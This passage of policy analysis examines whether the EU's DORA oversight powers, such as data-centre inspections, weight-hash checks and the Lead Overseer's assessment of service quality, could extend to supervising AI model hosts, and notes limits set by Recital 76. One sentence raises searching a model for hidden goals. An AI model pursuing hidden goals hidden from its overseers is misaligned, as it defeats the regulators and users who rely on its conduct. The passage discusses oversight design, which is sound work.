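Most of DORA's other access rights would reveal little about how a model behaves, such as whether it gives dangerous drug advice. An inspector in Cedar's data centre could check the locks, the backups and the list of people who can copy the weights. With Alder's help, the inspector could also compare hashes to confirm that Cedar had the right weights.

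The Lead Overseer's assessment includes the "quality" of services, which DORA lists alongside security, availability and continuity as part of how a company manages technology risk. A supervisor could plausibly use this to investigate corrupted model output like that in Anthropic's 2025 faults. It would be much harder to justify a search for hidden goals in a model that was working normally.

The European Parliament and Council wrote in Recital 76 that direct oversight appears suitable only for digital resilience in finance and should not become a model for supervising other areas of financial services. This doesn't prevent a future AI law from using similar powers, but such a law would probably need stronger penalties for the hosts themselves. Financial supervisors can put pressure on a host by ordering any of its thousands of regulated customers to stop using its service, whereas many of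 the companies that use AI models have no comparable supervisor.
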